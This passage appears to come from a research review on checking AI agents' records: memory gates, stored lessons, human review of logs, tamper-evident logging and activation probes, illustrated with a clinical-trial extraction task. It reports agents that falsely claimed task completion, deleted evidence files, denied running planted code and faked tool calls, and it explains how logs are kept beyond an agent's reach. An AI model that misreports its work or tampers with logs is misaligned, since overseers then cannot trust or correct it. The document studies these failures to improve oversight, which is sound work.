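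Without the gate, the false share was 50% in every test. A filter that accepted facts at random left it close to 50%, so storing fewer facts doesn't help by itself. With three other models, the false share was also lower than with no gate, and the best of them lowered it to about 19% in the long conversations. But the two conversation tests had only 50 and 41 pairs of facts, and the gate rejected many correct facts when the evidence was implicit or spread over many turns.

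Chen and colleagues tested a simpler gate, which accepted an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the entries the model had just retrieved. The gate helped or did no harm when most entries in the store were true at the start, but it made all five models worse when most were false. In a later test with three models, the average share of false entries at the end was 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate, and above 99% for each model with it.

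Run A in the table above shows why. At its first step, seven of the eight entries were false, but the model still gave the true answer. A majority gate would have rejected that answer and every later true answer for as long as false entries were in the majority, so the model's ability to recover would have been useless.

The two gates differ mainly in what they compare a new entry with. On the synthetic documents, ConsistencyGate used the source text, which didn't change when the agent made a mistake. In the conversation tests, it used the agent's memory, but the researchers had put the correct facts there first. A majority gate uses the agent's earlier entries, so it protects the store if most of them are correct but entrenches the errors if most are false.

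ConsistencyGate's benefits should therefore carry over where the source is available and states the fact plainly, as a trial report usually does. If the only evidence is an agent's own memory and nobody has verified it, ConsistencyGate could probably fail in the same way as the majority gate. The experiments didn't test this, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to more elaborate gates. In the trial review, a correction from 121 to 112 would pass a check against report 31 but could fail a check against a ledger in which three entries rely on the old number.

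Another approach is to store different kinds of entry separately. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. A memory system turns this into the general fact that ibuprofen is effective for headaches, and a later answer recommends it to someone with asthma, for whom it can be dangerous. The paper's system keeps general facts, single events and rules of behaviour in three stores and compares a new entry only with others of its kind.

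Ha and colleagues also traced errors in a set of long conversations to the stage where they began. When the conversation gave too little evidence to answer a question and the system answered anyway, 97.7% of the errors came from what it had written to memory. When the conversation did contain the evidence and the answer was wrong, 63.8% of the errors began at retrieval. Checks on new entries should therefore do more to prevent unsupported answers than to fix answers that miss available evidence.

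### Stored episodes and stored lessons

An agent can keep a history of what it did, called an episode, or a lesson it drew from that history. For example, an episode might include "The export failed on 3 March with a timeout", and the lesson drawn from it might be "Don't use the export tool". A lesson is shorter and easier to apply, but it leaves out the conditions under which it was true.

Wang and colleagues compared the two on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments, using three open models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. In a fourth design, the agent stored only episodes. For each new task, it could retrieve similar episodes, write temporary guidance from them, and discard the guidance afterwards.

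| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Episodes | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Episodes and lessons | 49.3% |
| Episodes, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |

A basic agent with no memory averaged about 41%, so every kind of memory helped on average. But adding stored lessons to stored episodes lowered the average. On the science tasks with Llama-4-Scout, the agent with both kinds of memory succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the agent with no memory.

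The fourth design also had the advantage of learning from past results when to use the episodes directly, when to write guidance and which kind to write, so a separate test isolates the effect of storage better. In that test, two versions of the agent wrote guidance in the same way, but only one stored it for later. The version that discarded its guidance did better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 points. The largest gain was on household tasks with Llama-4-Scout, where success was 54.7% with temporary guidance and 26.7% with stored guidance.

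Lessons can still help. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct lessons that the researchers supplied, and 20% with incorrect ones. It is hard to know which lessons are correct and whether they still apply. Temporary guidance can also pass on errors, since bad guidance can shape an episode that later sessions read.

For the trial review, the equivalent is to keep the extraction table, with its quotations and the history of each correction, and have a later session rederive general claims such as "the drug worked better in large trials" when needed. This takes more computing time than reading the old claim, but perhaps less than expected. In the experiments, the design with temporary guidance averaged the fewest model calls of the four, because the agent could skip writing the guidance and sometimes finished tasks in fewer steps.

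### Lessons drawn from chance

A lesson can be wrong even if the agent describes the episode accurately. Suppose a tool has worked in 270 of its last 300 runs and an alternative has worked in 180 of 300. The agent chooses the first tool, and it fails. The first tool's success rate has fallen only from 90% to 89.7%, so the agent should choose it again next time. But an agent that has to write a lesson after every failure may well write that the tool is unreliable.

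*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 current models and 256 invented tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. A scripted earlier run used the more reliable tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. The new session also had the full success counts for both tools, which the prompt described as authoritative.

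The fresh sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for those that read an irrelevant note instead, even though both groups knew about the same failure. When the latest run had succeeded, sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The lesson seems to have mattered mainly by making sessions overreact to a failure that would otherwise have had little effect on their choice.

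Some of these choices were defensible. In half of the tasks, the log didn't show whether failures were independent, so a recent failure might have meant that the tool was currently broken. The effect was about 18 points in those tasks and 4 points in the others, where the log listed failures as one-off events. Choosing the worse tool was clearly wrong only in the second group.

The effect also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four others were clearly affected, one of the six by 35 points. For three Claude 5.5 models and two GPT-6 models, the effect was under 10 points and in some cases close to zero. The opposite mistake, in which a lucky success makes a bad tool look good, showed up little, if at all.

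When Nakayashiki added three sentences to the instructions for writing lessons, asking the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Another instruction, which was the same after success and failure and let the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither version met the study's standard for reducing harm in every model. The tasks involved one lesson and one choice, so they don't show how the effect would build up over many sessions, or how often real agents face such a choice.

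### Audits by the same model or a different one

A later instance can audit the record as well as use it. Like the fresh call in Diehl and Lim's system, it starts without the plans and half-finished arguments that may have caused errors in the first session. It also has room in its context to reread the sources.

A fresh context doesn't give the auditor a different way of reading, though. If a model reads "160 patients were randomised" as the number analysed, a new session of the same model may well do the same, and its approval then adds little. Misleading notes can also influence an auditor that starts with a fresh context. In Nakayashiki's experiment, each reader was a new session that could see the evidence, and a misleading lesson still changed some of its choices.

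A different model should share fewer of the writer's blind spots, but there is little direct evidence of this. A synthetic test by Zhang and Li comes close to a comparison. Qwen2.5-32B wrote all the facts, both correct and incorrect, and four models then checked them with the same settings.

| Model that checked Qwen2.5-32B's facts | False share of stored facts |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (the same model) | 1.19% |
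| Gemma 4 31B | 1.57% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20% |

Two of the other models let through fewer errors than Qwen, and one let through slightly more. However, Qwen had written these errors on request. An auditor from the same model is most likely to miss errors the writer believed to be true, and this test contained few if any of those.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen the lessons that Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote while learning to shop online. Screening raised success from 38.7% to 46.0% for the agent that relied on stored lessons. When the researchers added the screened lessons to the agent that used temporary guidance, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Lessons that pass an outside check can therefore still reduce an agent's success. Qwen didn't screen its own lessons, so the first agent's improvement may have come from GPT-5.5 being a stronger model rather than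 a different one.

Using another model still seems worthwhile when it costs little more, because the auditor has no incentive to repeat the writer's mistakes. But it isn't enough on its own. The multiple-choice tests of extraction errors showed that different models often choose the same wrong answer, and Anthropic's engineer had to tune a separate evaluator before its grades were useful.

How the audit works probably matters as much as who does it. An auditor that reads "121 participants" and then opens report 31 may look for a way to confirm the number. It is safer if the harness gives the auditor only the report and the column definition, then compares the value the auditor extracts with the recorded one. The model that made the record can audit it in a fresh session, though a different model would be better for columns whose definitions are easy to misread.

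The auditor should also record what it compared. Otherwise three later sessions could each mark trial 31 as "confirmed" after reading only the extraction table, and a fourth couldn't tell that nobody had opened the report since the first session.

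## How well do people review agents' records?

A person who doubts an agent's record can read the execution log instead, but logs are long. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents made an average of about 61 tool calls. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read each call and its result, an average session takes about 20 minutes. In general:

reading time = number of agents × calls per agent × seconds per call

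| Work to review | Tool calls | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, average session | 61 | 20 minutes |
| One agent, session ten times as long | 610 | 3.4 hours |
| 20 agents, average sessions | 1,220 | 6.8 hours |
| 20 agents, sessions ten times as long | 12,200 | 68 hours |

Twenty seconds is probably too low an estimate. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had two researchers label each step in 96 runs by web-browsing agents as needed or not needed to check the answer. This took about 20 hours for 1,177 steps, so each researcher spent at least 30 seconds per step.

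### What reviewers do instead

The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work, and most relied on shortcuts when reviewing the results. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This is risky because agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Others treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, or skimmed the changed files and the agent's summary.

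Developers also tended to trust the agent more in areas they knew less about. One read every line of a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

Some developers were much stricter, and one read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system. But careful review is hard to sustain, because an agent asked to fix one fault may change other code, and the developer then has to review it all again. The interviews date from mid-2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks. We can learn from the interviews how developers review, but not how many errors those developers miss.

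In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention to the plan, lost interest as the agent produced pages of text, and mostly judged the work by whether the final spreadsheet looked right. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first one did. Four people and one task are too few to measure how well people review agents' work, and a reviewer may not need to know how many functions a script has.

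### Finding planted errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

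In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic check | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks and missed it | 23 |
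| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed it | 28 |

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

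The 39% depends on the defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The hospital group should probably choose a reviewer who knows clinical trials well rather than one who uses agents every day.

### Automation bias and tidy records

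*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for independent evidence. A related problem is *complacency*, where people monitor a system less closely after it has worked well for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of complacency within about an hour of work. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when they had one correct result in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

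A tidy record could encourage both problems. A reviewer who finds the page numbers and quotations correct in the first 20 cells of the extraction table may skim the next 20. Reviewers reasonably take page numbers as a sign of care, because a person who supplies one for every value has usually opened the page. But a model can produce a page number or a tick with almost no effort.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this for checklists. In the last of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web agent had answered questions correctly. For half of the questions, they had a trace of the agent's steps with screenshots. For the other half, they also had a list of the agent's assumptions and a checklist of requirements, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. The researchers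 filled in the checklist themselves but followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick, much as if the agent had ticked it itself.

| Measure | Trace only | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per question | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
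| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, the checklist didn't help participants catch more wrong answers, but they were more confident in the ones they missed when they used it. With only 12 participants, this rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to it.

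In an earlier study with simpler designs, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. They rejected 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they had a list of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between designs, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this gap. One participant pointed out that a reviewer who follows the agent's citations retraces its steps, which makes it hard to notice a better source that the agent never opened.

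*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that, like a ledger, links claims in a model's answers about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they didn't rely on its answers significantly less in their writing. The researchers suggest that learning the interface may have left participants with less attention for editing.

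No one in these studies reviewed a ledger, extraction table or checklist that an agent had kept during a long task. People in the medical studies verified extraction tables, but those studies didn't compare a neat table with a rough one containing the same errors. It is plausible that neater records make reviewers miss more errors, but this is untested.

### Magentic-UI: reviewing the plan first

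People can also review an agent's plan before it starts work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source interface for this, built on Magentic-One. The Orchestrator asks the user about anything unclear in the request, then writes a plan in ordinary sentences. The user can edit any step, and the agents don't start until the user accepts the plan.

During the run, the user can pause the agents, change the remaining steps or take over the browser. The system also prompts the user for approval before high-stakes actions, such as confirming a booking. At the end, the user can review the agents' actions or ask follow-up questions.

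The main argument for early review is that it saves time. A run may last hours, so it is much quicker to correct a misunderstanding beforehand than to discover it in the result. The user may also know something that the agent doesn't. In one example, the agent plans to buy a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's website officially sells it and changes that step.

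In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with 12 people who hadn't used it before. Each ran three tasks at once and could edit the plans and intervene. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices were wrong. In the wrong pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the browser's cart contained only two.

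In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Reading the plan wouldn't have exposed the estimate, because the agent made it only after failing to find the price. Participants valued having control and being asked clarifying questions. But the study had no group without the plan editor, so it is unclear how many errors early review prevented.

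*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested oversight strategies with 48 participants who supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve participants' ability to correct such actions as much once they were visible.

Early and late review catch different errors. Before the trial review starts, a person could spend ten minutes on the definitions of the extraction table's 15 columns and specify that "participants" means those analysed, not those randomised. This could prevent the same mistake in 40 cells. It wouldn't stop the agent from copying 112 as 121, which someone can find only by checking the finished table. Late review comes too late for irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail.

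### Directing limited attention

Reviewers could probably do better in the same amount of time. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues labelled, only 25% of the steps were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts, dead ends and routine navigation. If the same were true of an average coding session, a reviewer could read the useful part in about five minutes, instead of spending 20 minutes on the whole session.

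Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters. A reviewer can then see, for instance, that the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city, and correct the search on the page itself. HANSEL found 86% of the pages the researchers labelled as evidence, and 80% of the pages it picked were correct. In a test with 14 participants, it reduced the time and effort they spent on tasks they completed correctly. That comparison leaves out the tasks they got wrong, so it doesn't show whether they missed fewer errors.

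Automatic flags can also help. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants readily noticed faulty code when the automatic check failed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest flagging claims such as "all tests pass" when no action in the log verified them. *CURA* (2026) describes alarms for agents that operate a computer. The alarms are based on screenshots and traces of the agents' calls instead of the agents' own reports.

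Too many flags would again give reviewers more than they can check carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second can be less safe, because routine cases use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. Choosing which actions to send is difficult, though. When reviewers labelled 125 actions by whether they were too risky to run automatically, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52).

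Risk is easier to define in the trial review. The hospital group could check every cell in the column that the main finding is based on, then the cells with quotations that software couldn't find in the reports, and spend the remaining time on a random sample.

### Errors found per hour

People may like an interface, or feel more confident with it, without catching more errors. A fair test of a record's format would plant known errors and measure

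errors found per hour = planted errors correctly identified ÷ hours of review

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, participants caught about 4.4 wrong answers per hour with the checklist, hardly more than the 4.2 they caught with the trace alone.

The hospital group could run such a test on a copy of its extraction table with 30 wrong values among the 600 cells. Half of the reviewers would get the table with quotations, page numbers and ticks, and the other half only the values. Both groups would have the same reports and two hours to work. A reviewer who checked random cells at two minutes each and noticed every error would find about 1.5 errors per hour. A format or a set of flags is useful if reviewers find errors faster than that with it.

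The time limit matters because it forces reviewers to choose what to check. *U-Lens* (2026) set a similar limit by giving each participant five "verification credits" to use on a model's answer. The hospital's test should also count false alarms. It should leave a few rows out of the table, since a format that helps people check the cells they can see could distract them from missing rows. It should count serious errors separately, or a reviewer could score well by finding only trivial ones.

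## What can a model's record be checked against?

The same model writes the extraction table, the ledger and the checklist, so a reviewer also needs evidence from outside the model. The trial reports are the best evidence for checking a single value. The reviewer can check the model's account of its work against four other sources.

| Source | What it can establish in the trial review | What it misses |
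|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The agent opened report 31 and received its text | Whether the model understood the text |
| Files and databases | The table has 40 rows and gives 121 for trial 31 | Earlier contents, and how the value got there |
| Rerunning the work | A script produces the same average from the same table | What the first session did, and errors that both runs make |
| Measurements inside the model | Its internal activity resembles activity seen before false reports | Which statement is false |

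### What a log has to contain

An execution log is the most direct evidence of what an agent did, but only if it has enough detail. Nian and colleagues measure this with two quantities:

coverage = relevant actions that appear in the log ÷ all relevant actions

fidelity = average share of the necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions

Suppose an auditor needs four fields each time the agent opens a report: the time, the tool, the filename and the text returned. If the log lists all 40 openings but records only the time and the tool, its coverage is 1 and its fidelity is 0.5. The auditor can tell that the agent opened something 40 times, but not that it opened 40 different reports.

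A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the review protocol requires a person to approve every excluded trial and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't determine whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a rule: complied, violated and undecidable.

The log may also be split into several pieces. To measure how much agents had read, Smyth and colleagues had to add the session records of any subagents to the main transcript. An auditor with only the lead agent's log might find a subagent's message that it had extracted trials 1 to 20, but no record of the files it opened.

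Even a complete log shows only that text entered the model's context. Agents in OverclaimBench missed some defects even after reading every relevant line. In the trial review, the log might contain "112 participants" just before the tool call that saved 121, and a script could catch that mismatch. The script would not catch the error in trial 8, where the agent copied 160 correctly but recorded the number randomised as the number analysed.

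### When the final files hide what happened

An auditor can easily inspect the current state of a file or database, but will find it hard to tell from that alone how it got there. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an auditor could miss by checking only the current state. They gave 15 models a routine data-processing task in a folder where they had planted a file with unwanted code. If the agent's work caused the code to run, the code left a harmless marker file.

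A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that appeared, changed, moved or disappeared. The researchers counted the code as having run only if both the monitor and the agent's command history showed that it had. It ran in 62 of the 90 trials.

| What happened in these 62 trials | Trials |
|---|---|
| The agent expressed some awareness of the risk | 46 |
| The final report mentioned the security problem | 13 |
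| The final report denied that the code had run | 3 |
| The marker file was gone or overwritten at the end | 10 |

In the three trials with false denials, the independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The agent in the trial with 19 executions, which ran on GLM-5.3, claimed that the planted file had never run. A user would have had little reason to doubt these reports, because an agent that volunteers a security problem seems candid. Three cases are too few to estimate how common such denials are. They also don't prove that the agents meant to deceive, since an agent may not notice that its own commands triggered the code.

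An auditor who looked only at the final files could have misjudged 11 trials. In ten of them the unwanted code had left a marker, but the agent had deleted it in six and overwritten it in four. In the other trial the code had never run, but the agent had saved its own report where the marker would have been.

The figure of 62 out of 90 shouldn't be taken as a rate for ordinary work. Yang and colleagues used one simple harness with no network access, ran each model only six times, and noted that agents may have suspected they were being tested. Even with these limits, the three reports contradict the logs.

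### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The model doesn't write the execution log, but an agent with enough access to the machine may be able to falsify what the log records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

The software that captures events therefore has to run where the agent can't change it. In the trial review, the harness could send each event to a separate machine for which the agent has no password. The agent could alter a log kept in the project folder about as easily as it could alter the ledger.

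A second, separately run source also helps, because an agent would have to falsify both in the same way. Yang and colleagues had the file monitor as well as the command history. If the hospital's agent downloads the reports from a publisher's website, the publisher's server may keep its own log of the downloads. An agent that fetched only 31 reports couldn't add the other nine to that log.

### A hash chain with three entries

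Storing a log elsewhere makes it harder to change, while a hash chain makes changes detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and software computes the new entry's hash from both parts:

hash of entry 2 = *H*(text of entry 2, hash of entry 1)

Here *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. The table shows three entries from the trial review. The hashes are invented, and real ones would be much longer.

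| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report 31 opened | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | Trial 31 has 121 participants | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | Trial 31 is one of the trials with at least 120 participants | 9c07 | e35d |

If someone changes 121 to 112 in entry 2, that entry's hash becomes, say, 2b88, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 9c07. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the person would have to put 2b88 into entry 3, which would change entry 3's hash, and then update every later entry in the same way.

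An agent that controls the whole file could do all of this in a moment, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the agent can't reach it, or the harness has to sign that hash with a key the agent doesn't have. This also protects against an agent removing entries from the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with no broken links.

In this example, the edit that broke the chain was correct and the original entry was wrong. A hash chain protects an entry's integrity, meaning that the text is still what the model first wrote, whether or not the entry is true. The correction belongs in a fourth entry. The chain also can't reveal missing work. If the agent never recorded that it skipped nine reports, the links between the other entries will still be valid.

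Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added after a record is written can't establish that nobody altered the record in between. If the hospital group signs the ledger on Friday, an auditor still can't rule out a change made on Wednesday.

### The cost of protected logs, and what survives without them

Protected logging takes very little time. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a tool that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. For an agent that makes 61 calls, the average in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions, the total delay would be about half a second.

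False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, but it also raised an alarm on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, about half of 61-call sessions would have at least one false alarm, which a person might have to deal with.

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects to see how well existing systems meet the basic requirements. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of cases, the problem was a tool that accepted input from the model without validating it. They argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

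This evidence is indirect because the scan looked for security problems and didn't examine any logs. The total may also include many false positives. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned another project with a later version of the tool, it classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected a deliberate design choice.

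Nian and colleagues also studied how an auditor can work out which agent wrote each passage of a shared text when no log survives. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can then look for these patterns. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a separate test with all agent names removed, its attribution score was only 21% to 24%, although the other methods scored 0% to 4%.

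The method works only if someone sets it up before the agents start writing. It can recover authorship but not actions that left no text, so it couldn't reveal which trial reports an agent had opened. Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves and haven't yet combined them in a full audit of one system.

### Running the work again

Rerunning a script is a strong check on a calculation, though a matching result confirms only the arithmetic. If the same script and table give a different average from the one in the final report, the reported number is wrong or something has changed since the agent calculated it.

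Rerunning a model is a weaker check because its output varies, so a clean second run does not show that the first was clean. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.8-max triggered the unwanted code in one trial and avoided it in another under the same conditions.

Some work, such as sending an e-mail, can't be repeated safely, and some can't be repeated exactly because a website or database has changed since. In those cases, the auditor depends on what the harness saved during the original run.

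### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) searched these activations for signs that an agent was about to claim it had completed a task when it hadn't. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, for each of three open models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B.

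The training data came from runs on both solvable and impossible tasks. A task might be impossible because a file-reading tool was broken, for example, or because the document didn't exist. Since the researchers knew which tasks were impossible, annotators only had to read the final report and decide whether it claimed or implied success.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Task completed and reported as completed | 1,431 |
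| Task impossible, and the report admitted a problem | 839 |
| Task impossible, but the report claimed or implied completion | 940 |

At each step, the software saves the activations from one layer of the model just before it starts to write. It then joins three sets of numbers end to end. The first, *h*₁, comes from the first step, when the model has just received the task. The second, *m*, is an average over the two or three steps before the final report, with more weight on later ones. The third, *h*ₜ, comes from the step that produces the report. The probe turns the combined list *z* into a risk between 0 and 1:

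*z* = [*h*₁; *m*; *h*ₜ]

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*z* + *b*))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the risk is high for false reports and low for honest ones. The probe can also run during a task by using the current step instead of the final one.

On tasks held out from training, the probes caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and 73% to 78% of their alarms were correct. They gave a randomly chosen false report a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest one 91% to 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93). The best language-model judge, which could read the agent's log and files, had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.84. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so a current model might do better.

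The probe's task may also have been easier than these scores suggest. Most of the honest runs were successes on solvable tasks, so a probe could classify many of them correctly just by detecting that nothing had gone wrong. It is harder to tell a false report from an honest admission of the same failure, and the main scores don't measure this separately. The probe also transferred unevenly to new tasks. When the researchers left web-search tasks out of the training data, the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.498 on them, no better than chance. A few labelled examples raised it to 0.842.

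Xu and colleagues then used the risk score to correct agents as they worked. If the risk goes above 0.5, the agent has to stop and check whether it obtained the required evidence, whether any tool failed, and whether it used a substitute source. If the risk is still high when the agent writes its final report, the agent can revise the report up to twice.

In tests on impossible tasks with two models and three prompts, false completion reports fell from an average of 56.9% to 16.3%. That is a drop of 40.6 percentage points, or about 71% in relative terms, though the paper's abstract calls it a 40.6% reduction. A prompt that asked for honesty produced much of this reduction on its own, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 73.6% to 33.1%. Adding the correction step lowered it to 9.8%. The researchers didn't test ordering the same self-check in every run, so it is unclear how much of the improvement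 depends on the probe.

Problems that are detected aren't always corrected. In one run, an agent couldn't get the document it had to analyse, so it used another with a similar title. The probe gave high risk scores several times, including after both revisions of the report, but the final version still included the claim that the research note had been "successfully created and saved". The hospital's agent could similarly take a missing result from a press release.

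The method also needs access to the model's activations. The hospital group could get these by running an open model itself, but could get them from a closed model only if the provider made them available. Each model needs its own probe, and Xu and colleagues didn't test agents trained to evade one. The probe would probably not flag 121 either, because its training examples were false claims of completion, not misread numbers.

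### What Article 12 and the IETF draft ask for

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, on the law firm's guide to the Act, gives the purposes these logs must serve:

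- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only summarises published trials may not count as high-risk.

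If it did, its ledger would probably not satisfy Article 12, which requires events to be recorded automatically, because a model can leave events out of its ledger. The harness would have to record the events, and the ledger could then be used to explain them.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that an ordinary log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from a person who was supposed to oversee the system but didn't. This is the paper's reading of Article 12, not a regulator's. A ledger that records the reviewer's corrections and approvals could fill part of the gap if the software confirms who made them.

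Engineers are also working on a common format for such evidence. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The current version is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. In mid-November it was still an individual draft with no formal standing, so nobody had to comply with it.

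In the draft's example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out which agent was at fault, an auditor needs records from every party. The draft proposes that the user's software, the agents and the outside services each record their own part, with a shared identifier linking the records. The parties can add signed evidence of where a record came from, or register it in an independent log so that nobody can later deny it existed.

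This design could include a model-written ledger, because Kühlewind and Birkholz expect agents to record their decisions and actions. But they want the store to be separate from the agent, since an agent's own records can't by themselves prove to an outsider what it did. They also allow an agent's operator to run the store, which requires outsiders to trust that operator more. For the hospital group, the ledger could supply the agent's reason for choosing 10 weeks over 12 in trial 17, while the harness and the publisher's server supplied evidence of which reports it had opened.
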